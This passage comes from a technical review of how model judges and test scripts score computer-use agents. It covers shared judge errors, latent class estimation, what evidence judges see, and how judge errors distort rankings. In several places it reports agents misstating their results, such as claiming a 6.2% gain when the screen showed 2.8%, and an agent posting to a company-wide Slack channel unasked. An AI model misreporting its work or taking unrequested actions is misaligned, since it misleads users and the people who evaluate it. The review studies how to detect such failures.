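Agreement is more useful for choosing training data, because developers can throw away the disputed runs. *OSReward*'s training set includes a run only if several strong judges were nearly unanimous about it, which kept about 85% of the runs they judged. This rule removes many of the errors that only one judge makes, but failures that all the judges mistake for successes stay in the training set.

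### Five models with one screenshot

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, March 2026) compared five older models as judges on three desktop benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three small open models. Each received only the instruction and the final screenshot, and the benchmarks' own verdicts served as the reference labels. GPT-4o and Claude agreed most closely overall, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.76. Kappas for the other nine pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.69.

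The researchers emphasise how much the models disagreed, especially on the Windows and Linux tasks. But the same numbers imply a great deal of shared error. The table gives estimates for GPT-4o and Claude, assuming that the two models had similar pass rates:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o wrong | Claude wrong | Kappa | Judges disagree, at most | Both wrong, at least | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
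| macOSWorld | 9% | 11% | 0.76 | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 29% | 25% | 0.66 | 17% | 18% | 7% |
| OSWorld | 23% | 21% | 0.71 | 15% | 15% | 5% |

On OSWorld, about two thirds of each model's apparent errors were shared with the other model, far more than in *OSReward*. There are probably two reasons. First, a single screenshot often can't show whether a task succeeded, so both models lacked the same evidence. Second, some of the overlap came from wrong reference labels. When a script wrongly failed a run that both models correctly passed, the comparison counted it as a shared error.

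*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* compares two model judges with human labels. The judges agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.71. On the runs that people reviewed, the two judges differed from each other only 11 times, but each differed from each human group at least 19 times. For each human group, there must therefore have been at least 8 runs on which both judges gave the same verdict and the group gave a different one.

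### Evidence from text tasks

Researchers have studied shared errors more closely on text, where labels are cheaper. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

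Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The two judges in the example at the start of this section, which share half their errors, have a φ of 0.41 and about 1.4 effective votes.

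Very different kinds of model can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return probabilities without written reasoning. In September 2026 they examined the wrong answers in which Jev, a decision model, was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The labels may explain part of this agreement. On most of the rating tasks, nearly all the judges gave lower scores than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

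*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, seems to show that automated judges mostly make different mistakes. In June 2026, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The paper concludes that each model has its own pattern of mistakes. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions as requirements when judging code.

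These percentages can make two judges look more independent than they are. Overlap usually means the number of cases both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. Two judges that share half their errors therefore overlap by only 33%, and independent judges that are each wrong 15% of the time overlap by 8%. The estimated overlap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in *OSReward* is 18%, in line with the June results. Strong models seem to make many separate errors, but they still share more than they would by chance.

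### Whether a script and a model fail more independently

There is good reason to expect a script and a model to share fewer mistakes than two models do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker did not use, because a worker and a judge that rely on the same outdated source can agree and both be wrong. It cites a payments result in which a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

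A script and a model usually use different evidence. For example, a cropped screenshot can't cause an error in the script's result, and a difference in quotation marks is unlikely to cause one in the model's.

The two judges may also tend to err in opposite directions, which limits how many errors they can share. In AgentRewardBench, the scripts gave 32 false passes and 130 false fails, while the GPT-4o judge gave 106 false passes and 50 false fails. They could therefore share at most 32 false passes and 50 false fails, or 82 errors in total. The scripts made 162 errors and the GPT-4o judge made 156, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 47% of the runs that each got wrong. If their errors had been independent given each run's true outcome, they would have shared about 26.

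The main published comparisons for computer use don't measure how many errors the judges share. *OpenComputer* reports that its scripts were wrong on 7 of 120 runs and its model judge on 25, so they could share anywhere from zero to seven errors. If the errors were independent, we would expect one or two shared errors. The overlap could be calculated from the number of disagreements, which would be 32 with no shared errors and 18 with seven. AgentRewardBench has a script verdict, model verdicts and an expert label for each test run, so researchers could count the shared errors there without new labelling.

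The protection that comes from a script and a model judge leaning in opposite directions can disappear when a model writes the script. Sun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash both to write scripts and to judge runs. Measured against OSWorld's official scripts, the model-written scripts wrongly passed 25.9% of failures and wrongly failed 21.9% of successes. The basic model judge had similar rates, 27.9% and 25.0%. With these rates, the judge could have made every error that the model-written scripts made, but similar rates don't prove that the errors fell on the same runs.

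Several causes can still make a script and a model wrong together:

- **An ambiguous instruction.** If a user wants the text inside some boxes aligned, but the script's author and the model both think the boxes themselves should be, they will pass the same wrong result.
- **A wrong expected answer.** A model that works out the answer for itself may catch the mistake. If the developer gives the model the reference answer, it is likely to repeat the script's error.
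- **An incomplete checklist.** *OpenComputer* gave its script and its model the same checklist, so a requirement missing from the list could escape both.
- **A broken task.** If a CAPTCHA blocks the only route to an answer, both judges will fail the run. That verdict is wrong if the developer is measuring the agent's ability.
- **One model family in both roles.** A model that misreads an instruction while writing the script may misread it again while judging the run. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes shared failures among model judges to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts.

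Repairing the script until it matches the model also makes the two judges less independent, so their agreement on the repaired criteria is then weak evidence that either is right.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Medical researchers have long had to estimate the accuracy of tests without a perfect test to compare them against. One method, latent class analysis, treats the true condition as a hidden variable and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of results.

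For two judges and one set of runs, there are five unknowns: the agent's success rate, and each judge's false-pass rate (the share of real failures it passes) and false-fail rate (the share of real successes it fails). Each run produces one of four pairs of verdicts. The counts of these pairs must add up to the number of runs, so only three are free to vary, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

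Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that a second set can supply the missing information. With R judges and S sets of runs, there are

(2ᴿ − 1) × S free counts and 2R + S unknowns

provided that each judge has the same error rates in every set and that the judges' errors are conditionally independent.

| Design | Free counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
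| Two judges, one set of runs | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two sets of runs | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one set of runs | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. These error rates were close to those found among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, where the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

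The equations always have a second solution in which success and failure swap places. Analysts rule it out by assuming that at least one test is better than chance.

The independence assumption is harder to justify. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example used two skin tests. If the assumption fails, the method can repeat the analyst's mistake from the start of this section. Suppose the two judges that are each wrong on 15% of runs and share half their errors score one agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks and another that succeeds on 70%. If the judges err equally often on successes and failures, the method estimates an error rate of 8% and success rates of 33% and 67%. These estimates reproduce the observed counts exactly because there are as many unknowns as counts, so the developer can't tell from the fit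 that the estimates are wrong.

### Why agents of different skill strain the method

The method also needs two groups with different success rates, and each judge must have the same error rates in both. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of a livestock infection in Tanzania, compared herds from pastoralist communities with other herds. The infection was more common among the pastoralists' animals, but the breeds were largely the same, so the researchers could reasonably expect the tests to work equally well in both groups.

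A weak agent and a strong agent are the obvious equivalent for computer use, since their success rates differ. But the strong agent may fail in less obvious ways, and a judge would then wrongly pass more of its failures. In the following invented example, two judges with identical error rates and conditionally independent errors score both agents:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent's success rate | 30% | 35% |
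| Strong agent's success rate | 70% | 85% |
| False-fail rate | 10% | 16% |
| False-pass rate | 10% for the weak agent, 30% for the strong agent | 7% for both |

Each judge passed 72% of the strong agent's runs, two percentage points above the true success rate. The method's correction increased the error from two points to 15.

Choosing two agents of similar skill would make their failures more alike, but Lewis and Torgerson (2012) warn in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that the method can perform very poorly when the groups have similar rates. Splitting one agent's runs into easy and hard tasks has the same drawback as comparing two agents, because failures on hard tasks may be harder to recognise.

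### Three judges and dependent errors

With a third judge, one set of runs is enough to estimate each judge's error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives the general method, developed for errors in patient records. The method starts with a guess at each run's true outcome, such as the majority verdict, and uses these guesses to calculate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the probability that each run succeeded, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

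This removes the need for two groups, but the three judges' errors must still be independent. A developer might choose one script and two models. Suppose all three are wrong on 15% of successes and 15% of failures, the agent succeeds half the time, and the two models share half their errors while the script's errors are independent. Because the models make many of the same mistakes, the method would estimate that each model is wrong on 8% of runs and the script on 21%, even though all three are equally accurate.

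Two judges can make the same mistakes for reasons other than similar design. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that every test for a disease may work better on severe cases, which makes the tests' errors coincide. Similarly, a run that is wrong in one small detail is hard for all judges, so their errors coincide too.

Analysts can add terms for the dependence, but each term adds an unknown. Allowing the two judges' errors to be related, separately for successes and failures, would leave nine unknowns and only seven counts. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe the same problem with medical tests, where the extended model no longer has a unique solution. Adding judges or sets of runs provides more counts, but according to *Estimating sensitivity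 and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, the estimates also depend on which form of dependence the analyst chooses.

Better methods of combining judges' verdicts recover little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method and an accuracy-weighted vote on the panels of models. Even with access to the correct answers, the established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

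These methods can still be useful when their assumptions roughly hold. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) used the Hui–Walter method on two machine-learning classifiers whose true error rates the researchers could check. Three of the four estimates were within about three percentage points of the true values. The fourth was 31%, while the true value was 21%.

Another approach is to add information from outside the verdicts. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) applies Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior estimates of the unknowns, to two classifiers and a single unlabelled dataset. Lewis and Torgerson stress that analysts must be able to justify their prior estimates, which can strongly influence the result. For computer-use judges, the best justification would be human labels on a sample of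 runs, including some on which the judges agree.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) finds every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, without assuming that their errors are independent. This can show that a pair of judges is not good enough. For example, if a developer needs both judges to be at least 95% accurate and they disagree on 12% of runs, at least one of them falls short. But the verdicts alone can't show that both judges meet the standard.

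## How a verdict depends on the evidence the judge is shown

Two model judges may make the same mistake because both reason badly or because neither was shown the evidence needed to judge the run correctly. A model that overlooks a visible error needs retraining or replacing, while a model that never received the right screenshot may only need better input.

A judge can wrongly pass a failed run because it overlooks evidence it was shown or because it was never shown that evidence. In *OSReward*, one failed run that misled judges ended with a spreadsheet formula that returned zero, although the source figures visible on the screen were not zero. In a phone task described by Sun and colleagues, the agent recommended a park even though a map 18 steps before the end had shown a closer one. Two of three judges passed the run, and a judge that received only the last few screenshots could not have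 seen the closer park.

Researchers can separate the effect of the judge model from the effect of the evidence by changing one and keeping the other the same. All 27 judges in *OSReward* received the same text and the same five screenshots, yet their accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 89.7%, so judgement alone makes a difference of up to 20 points. Longer reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for a weak judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, but by only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the strongest judges, experiments that change the evidence are more useful.

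### Removing the text or the screenshots

The *OSReward* researchers tested how much each part of the input mattered by changing one part at a time. They also reran judges on the same input with some randomness in the output, which shows how many verdicts change for no particular reason:

| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | less than half a point | 5–7% |
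| Agent's reasoning removed | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, judge rerun | little change | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots affected the verdicts no more than rerunning the judge did. Removing all the text affected them much more, especially on the web, where text the agent typed earlier may not appear in the last few screenshots.

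The table also shows how often the text misleads the judge. A changed pass-or-fail verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Removing all the text changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so about 15% of verdicts became wrong and about 8% became right. Removing only the reasoning made 6.7% wrong and 4.9% right. Some of the changed verdicts were probably borderline and would also have changed in a rerun.

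*OSReward* concludes that judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's own account. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the agent's reasoning mainly misled judges, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly. The list of actions seems to be the more useful part of the text, and it is harder for an agent to get wrong than a claim of success.

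A test in the July 2026 audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, seems to contradict the finding that screenshots matter little. The audit's two model judges reviewed the 150 recorded failures without screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 8 successes that the scripts had wrongly failed, down from 14 with screenshots, and Claude Sonnet found 6, down from 10. Agreement between the two judges also fell, from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.60.

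The two results are compatible, partly because the experiments removed different evidence. The *OSReward* judges always had at least one screenshot, and neighbouring screenshots are often similar. The audit's judges had no screenshots, so they could not check the agent's account against the screen.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude changed 13, or 8% to 9%, which is about what *OSReward* found when it simply reran a judge. Wrongly failed runs were rare, so a handful of changes in one direction removed almost half of those that each judge had found, though overall accuracy would barely have changed. The audit didn't rerun the judges with the screenshots included, so chance may explain part of the drop, although both judges found fewer wrongly failed runs without them.

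### Judging from the screen alone

Judges might rely on text because screenshots don't contain enough information, or because the models read them poorly. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Its judge, ExeVRM, receives the instruction and a video made from one frame per step. It never sees the agent's actions or reasoning, so claims of success in the reasoning can't persuade it.

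Most of each frame repeats the one before, and a long video at full resolution would not fit in memory during training. ExeVRM therefore drops image patches from large uniform areas, such as an empty background, and patches that have changed little since the last version it kept from the same position. Both steps should keep a newly opened menu or an edited word.

The training data had to include failures, but most public recordings show people completing tasks. To create failures, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a plausible instruction that a successful recording did not fulfil and name the step where the mismatch became clear. They also added about 23,000 runs by 30 agents on OSWorld and used the benchmark's scripts for the verdicts.

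In March 2026, ExeVRM reached 84.7% accuracy on the researchers' own test, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro. A fairly small model can therefore judge many runs from the screen alone. The comparison doesn't establish that video is better than text, because ExeVRM had trained for this task and the other models had not. ExeVRM may also have learned some of the scripts' mistakes from the OSWorld labels.

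### Why agreement falls on long runs

Agreement between model judges and OSWorld's scripts fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps. *OSReward* attributes the fall to the judges seeing only the final five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm everything in a long task.

That is plausible, but a different mix of runs could produce the same figures. Failed runs in *OSReward*'s own data are much longer than successful ones, so failures are probably more common among long runs, which gives a lenient judge more of them to pass. If failures made up 25% of short runs and 46% of long ones, a judge that passed 80% of failed runs, whatever their length, would wrongly pass 20% of short runs and 37% of long ones. These rates match the ones on OSWorld.

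Giving judges more screenshots has had mixed results. When *OSReward* varied the number from 1 to 16, each judge's accuracy moved by two or three points with no clear trend. Sun and colleagues found that extra final frames helped on the hard subset but made only a modest difference on the full set. Neither experiment measured the effect separately for long OSWorld runs. Adding frames from the end can also miss earlier evidence. Even the last 16 screenshots would not have included the map that showed the closer park.

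### Choosing the screenshots that matter

WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for web tasks, scores every screenshot in the run from 1 to 5 for relevance, discards those below a threshold and limits how many remain. WebVoyager's judge instead receives every screenshot, up to a default limit of 30, but not the agent's list of actions.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* objects to both methods because they put a large number of images into one request, which makes a small detail hard to find. Microsoft's Universal Verifier instead selects screenshots separately for each requirement. It works through a run in six steps:

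1. A model writes a rubric from the instruction alone. In early versions, one model wrote and scored the rubric together, and it tended to invent criteria that suited what the agent had done.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this gives 141 ratings.
3. The system keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, prefers later ones when ratings are tied, and has a model extract the evidence from them.
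4. A model scores the rubric first from the text of the run and then with the screenshots. If the agent's claim and a screenshot conflict, the screenshot takes precedence.
5. A separate check looks for side effects, such as an unrequested purchase, because the rubric's author can't foresee them all.
6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The system can repeat the last three steps and take the majority verdict.

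The fourth step can catch small made-up details. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the figure in the research abstract on the screen was 2.8%.

The rubric matters as much as the screenshots. One task asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by the performers. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned 5 out of 9 points and failed. Under the improved rubric, it earned 5 out of 6, enough to pass the 80% threshold. The researchers estimate that better rubric design alone produced about half of the verifier's gains in kappa.

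The rubric also has to avoid penalizing an agent twice for one mistake. In another task, the agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the wrong choice but not for the next step, because it looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. The final outcome was still a failure.

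### The Universal Verifier's accuracy

The researchers compared the three judges' verdicts with people's verdicts on the outcomes of two sets of web runs. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled 106. In the table, FP is the share of real failures that the judge passed, and FF is the share of real successes that it failed. The researchers did not report results on the 106 runs labelled by outside annotators for the Universal Verifier with the two older models.

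| Judge and model | Microsoft set: FP | FF | Kappa | Outside set: FP | FF | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 | – | – | – |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier, o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 | – | – | – |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
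| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

On the Microsoft set, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than the other judges whenever they used the same model, which a stricter threshold alone couldn't have achieved. Giving the older judges GPT-5.2 mostly made them stricter. WebJudge's false passes fell from 22% to 7%, but its false fails rose from 33% to 57%.

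The researchers credit the verifier's advantage to its design alone, but their results show that it also depends on how well the model reads the evidence. With GPT-4o in every role, the same design passed 36% of failed runs, compared with 1% with GPT-5.2.

On the outside set, the Universal Verifier's advantage comes partly from being stricter. With GPT-5.2, it wrongly passed 8% of failed runs, compared with 28% for WebVoyager's judge, but it also rejected more of the successful runs (31% against 18%). Its balanced accuracy was 80.5%, against 77% for WebVoyager's judge, a much smaller gap than the one in kappa (0.58 against 0.36).

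Both sets also favour the verifier. Its developer spent three weeks improving it against the Microsoft labels, while the other judges kept their original prompts. For the outside set, the table uses the labels annotators gave after seeing the verifier's reasoning. The verifier failed 62% of the runs that annotators had passed when labelling blind. The researchers didn't publish the other judges' results against the blind labels, so it's unclear how much of the verifier's lead would remain.

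The comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing better screenshots, because the Universal Verifier also has a rubric, scores each run twice and follows its own definition of success. A direct test would keep those features and replace only the selected screenshots with the last five.

### Letting the judge inspect the machine

Screenshots cannot show a judge anything that never appeared on the screen. VeriCUA, the judge built by Sun and colleagues, addresses this by examining the computer after the agent has stopped.

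VeriCUA inspects the machine before it writes its list of requirements. For example, an instruction to save a note doesn't specify where the application keeps its notes, so VeriCUA first finds the relevant folders and databases. It then chooses checks for each requirement, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. It can't change anything on the machine.

VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn the findings into a verdict. If the agent says it saved the note, VeriCUA treats that as a claim, which can suggest where to look but can't satisfy a requirement. VeriCUA can confirm a requirement from one reading of a saved file, but it needs two separate pieces of contrary evidence to reject one. If a necessary requirement remains unsettled and no other has failed, VeriCUA abstains.

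Those abstentions make its results hard to compare with those of a judge that always answers. The published percentages imply the following counts, measured against the benchmarks' scripts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model in both systems:

| Benchmark | Runs | Basic judge: right / wrong | VeriCUA: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 74 | 58 / 16 | 58 / 3 / 13 |
| OSWorld | 361 | 265 / 96 | 250 / 32 / 79 |
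| ScienceBoard | 169 | 121 / 48 | 109 / 10 / 50 |

VeriCUA gave no more correct verdicts than the basic judge, and fewer on two benchmarks, but it also gave far fewer wrong ones. That makes it better suited to selecting training data than to measuring a success rate, because it leaves 79 of the 361 OSWorld runs without a verdict.

A better way to test the effect of missing evidence is to keep the same judge, VeriCUA, and change only what it can inspect. On the 74 Android runs, a version restricted to the screen reached a verdict on 33, and 29 of those were right. When it could also run code to read files and stored data, it reached a verdict on 61, and 58 were right. In these runs, the model's main difficulty with only the screen was that it couldn't see the evidence it needed.

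Looking at the screen still helps a judge that can read files. In another Android test, Sun and colleagues combined three passes that used code and the text of the interface. When they added a fourth that could view images, agreement with the scripts rose from about 81% to 87%.

Measuring VeriCUA against the official scripts may overstate or understate its accuracy. On Android, VeriCUA could read every data store available to the official script, which makes agreement more likely even when both overlook something. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes were successes that the script had wrongly marked as failures. In a separate check of recorded runs, VeriCUA contradicted the benchmark's label 81 times. Another model, which was shown neither verdict, agreed with VeriCUA on 51 of these, with the label on 20 and with neither on 10.

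When VeriCUA has only a recording, its advantage depends on how hard the runs are. On the full *OSReward* set, it judged 87.2% of runs correctly, against 87.0% for a single request to the same model, but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.3% against 88.2%. On the hard subset, its accuracy was 70.4% against 57.0%, but its balanced accuracy was only 68.3% against 65.2%, so much of the gain came from rejecting more runs in a set made up mainly of failures. On recordings from WebArena, AndroidWorld and OSWorld, VeriCUA was 1.4 to 3.1 points more accurate than the best of three other judges that used the same model. Because of its extra searching, VeriCUA used more than 340,000 tokens (units of text or image data) per run on *OSReward*.

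### Letting the judge search the recording

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether letting a judge search a recording helps. Lù also led AgentRewardBench. AGENTHORIZON, released in October, has 1,373 items based on 166 hours of people working in desktop applications. The median recording has 121 steps.

The annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair makes both recordings failures, even though each shows a task done competently. For example, one instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, colouring it correctly and exporting the file. The work looks finished, so the judge can only detect the failure by noticing the wrong shape.

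Some judges received the whole recording in one request, with every screenshot reduced to 512 by 332 pixels. For some models, the researchers also combined four screenshots into one image. Other judges were coding agents that used tools to read the action log and choose which screenshots to open. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest items for the eight models tested both ways. The last column is the average number of screenshots opened per recording across the whole benchmark.

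| Model | Whole recording | With tools | Screenshots opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

Tools helped four models and hurt four. GPT-5.5 gained 12 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost 13 and ended up slightly below chance. One reason may be that Gemma saw little of the evidence. It could have opened any of the screenshots, but it usually looked at only one, the minimum that the prompt requested (last column).

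The lack of a consistent gain from tools doesn't seem to come from how Lù and colleagues chose the hard items. They selected items that three other models often got wrong when working with tools, which may have put the tool-using judges at a disadvantage. But the remaining, easier items should favor those judges, and tools improved only two of the eight models on them.

The program that connects a model to its tools also affects the score. On the hard items, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with OpenAI's Codex program, 70.4% with OpenCode and 51.2% with OpenHands. Each program manages screenshots and long records differently, so the experiment can't show which part of the setup helped GPT-5.5.

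These results are consistent with the Android experiment, where the tools helped VeriCUA by giving it files that the screen did not show. In AgentHorizon, the tools only let judges search a recording that the other judges had already received, so the benefit depended on whether the model could identify what to look for.

AgentHorizon also shows how much screenshots matter when the judge has no account from the agent. The recordings come from people, so they contain actions but no stated reasoning or claim of success. In a separate test, a judge given the instruction and the action log without screenshots had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. It scored 49.1%, no better than guessing, when given the instruction and only the final screenshot.

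Even a judge with the full recording of a run may not recognise what went wrong. Harmful side effects were the hardest type of failure for every judge to identify. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and named the right type of failure in only 24% of these cases. In one run with a harmful side effect, the agent posted a project update to a company-wide Slack channel that the user had not asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, but GPT-5.5 rejected it.

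When two judges disagree about a run like this, a list of the screenshots and files each one opened helps the developer find the cause. If the judge that passed the run never opened the screenshot with the channel's name, the developer should change how that judge searches. If it did open that screenshot, showing it more evidence of the same kind is unlikely to help.

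## What judge errors do to scores, rankings and training

Judges make some errors even when they have good evidence. For someone choosing between agents, those errors matter most if they put the wrong agent first. An inaccurate metric can still rank agents correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

A judge's passes include the real successes it recognises and the real failures it wrongly accepts. Let t be the agent's true success rate, s the judge's success recall, and f its false-pass rate, the share of real failures that it passes. The measured success rate is then

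m = s × t + f × (1 − t)

If a judge has a success recall (s) of 0.95 and a false-pass rate (f) of 0.30, an agent that truly succeeds on 40% of tasks gets a score of 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 56%. One that succeeds on 60% gets 69%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 13, but the better agent is still ahead. When the error rates are the same for both agents, the true gap is multiplied by s − f, which is 0.65 here, so the order holds as long as the judge passes successes more often than failures. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.3 times as many runs.

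Rearranging the formula gives a way to correct a score:

t = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the second agent, the correction gives (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges. Both papers estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of cases with human labels.

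Those estimates add their own uncertainty. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the corrected 60% would have a 95% range of roughly 53% to 67%, even if the measured rate were exact. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together. On the hard subset of *OSReward*, for example, Qwen3-VL-30B passed 98.8% of successes and 98.5% of failures. The correction would divide by the difference, 0.003, so a one-point error in the measured rate would become an error of more than 300 points in the corrected rate.

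The same paper also covers PPI++, which starts with the success rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled runs and on the sample. It doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. Suppose people find that 50% of the sample succeeded, while the judge passes 62% of the sample and 65% of the unlabelled runs. With a fraction of 0.6, the estimate is 50% + 0.6 × 3 points = 51.8%. The judge's leniency largely cancels out because it raises both pass rates.

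### When the order flips

The ranking is less secure if the judge's false-pass rate differs between agents. Suppose agent A succeeds on 50% of tasks and agent B on 60%, and the judge recognises 95% of the successes of both. A's failures look convincing, so the judge passes 40% of them, compared with 15% of B's:

| | True rate | False-pass rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 40% | 67.5% |
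| Agent B | 60% | 15% | 63% |

The worse agent now leads. The order would have flipped with any false-pass rate above 31% for A.

Applying the same correction to both agents can't fix this, because it always leaves the agent with the higher measured score ahead. With the average false-pass rate of 27.5%, the corrected scores would be 59% for A and 53% for B. A shared correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both agents, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls "judge invariance". A developer who doubts this assumption needs labelled runs from each agent.

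Such reversals happen in practice. In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge put the wrong agent ahead on WebArena because it overstated one agent's success rate far more than the other's. Scripts can also misrank agents. Zhu and colleagues note that the do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Even a few errors can reorder a leaderboard if the scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where agents could pass 5.2% of tasks without a correct repair. These errors made 24% of the top 50 positions wrong.

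### Two agents rescored on three benchmarks

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* shows how much a change of judge can alter published results. Microsoft's researchers used the Universal Verifier to rescore runs by Fara-7B, the company's small web agent, and by an agent built on GPT-5. In the table, each arrow goes from the score given by the benchmark's own judge to the Universal Verifier's score. The last column gives the original judge's false-pass rate for each agent, treating the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct.

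| Benchmark | Fara-7B | GPT-5 agent | Gap in points | False-pass rate, Fara-7B / GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% → 37.9% | 90.6% → 71.0% | 16.0 → 33.1 | 60% / 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% → 15.8% | 62.0% → 48.6% | 29.8 → 32.8 | 23% / 49% |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% → 23.2% | 62.5% → 39.9% | 22.9 → 16.7 | 25% / 49% |

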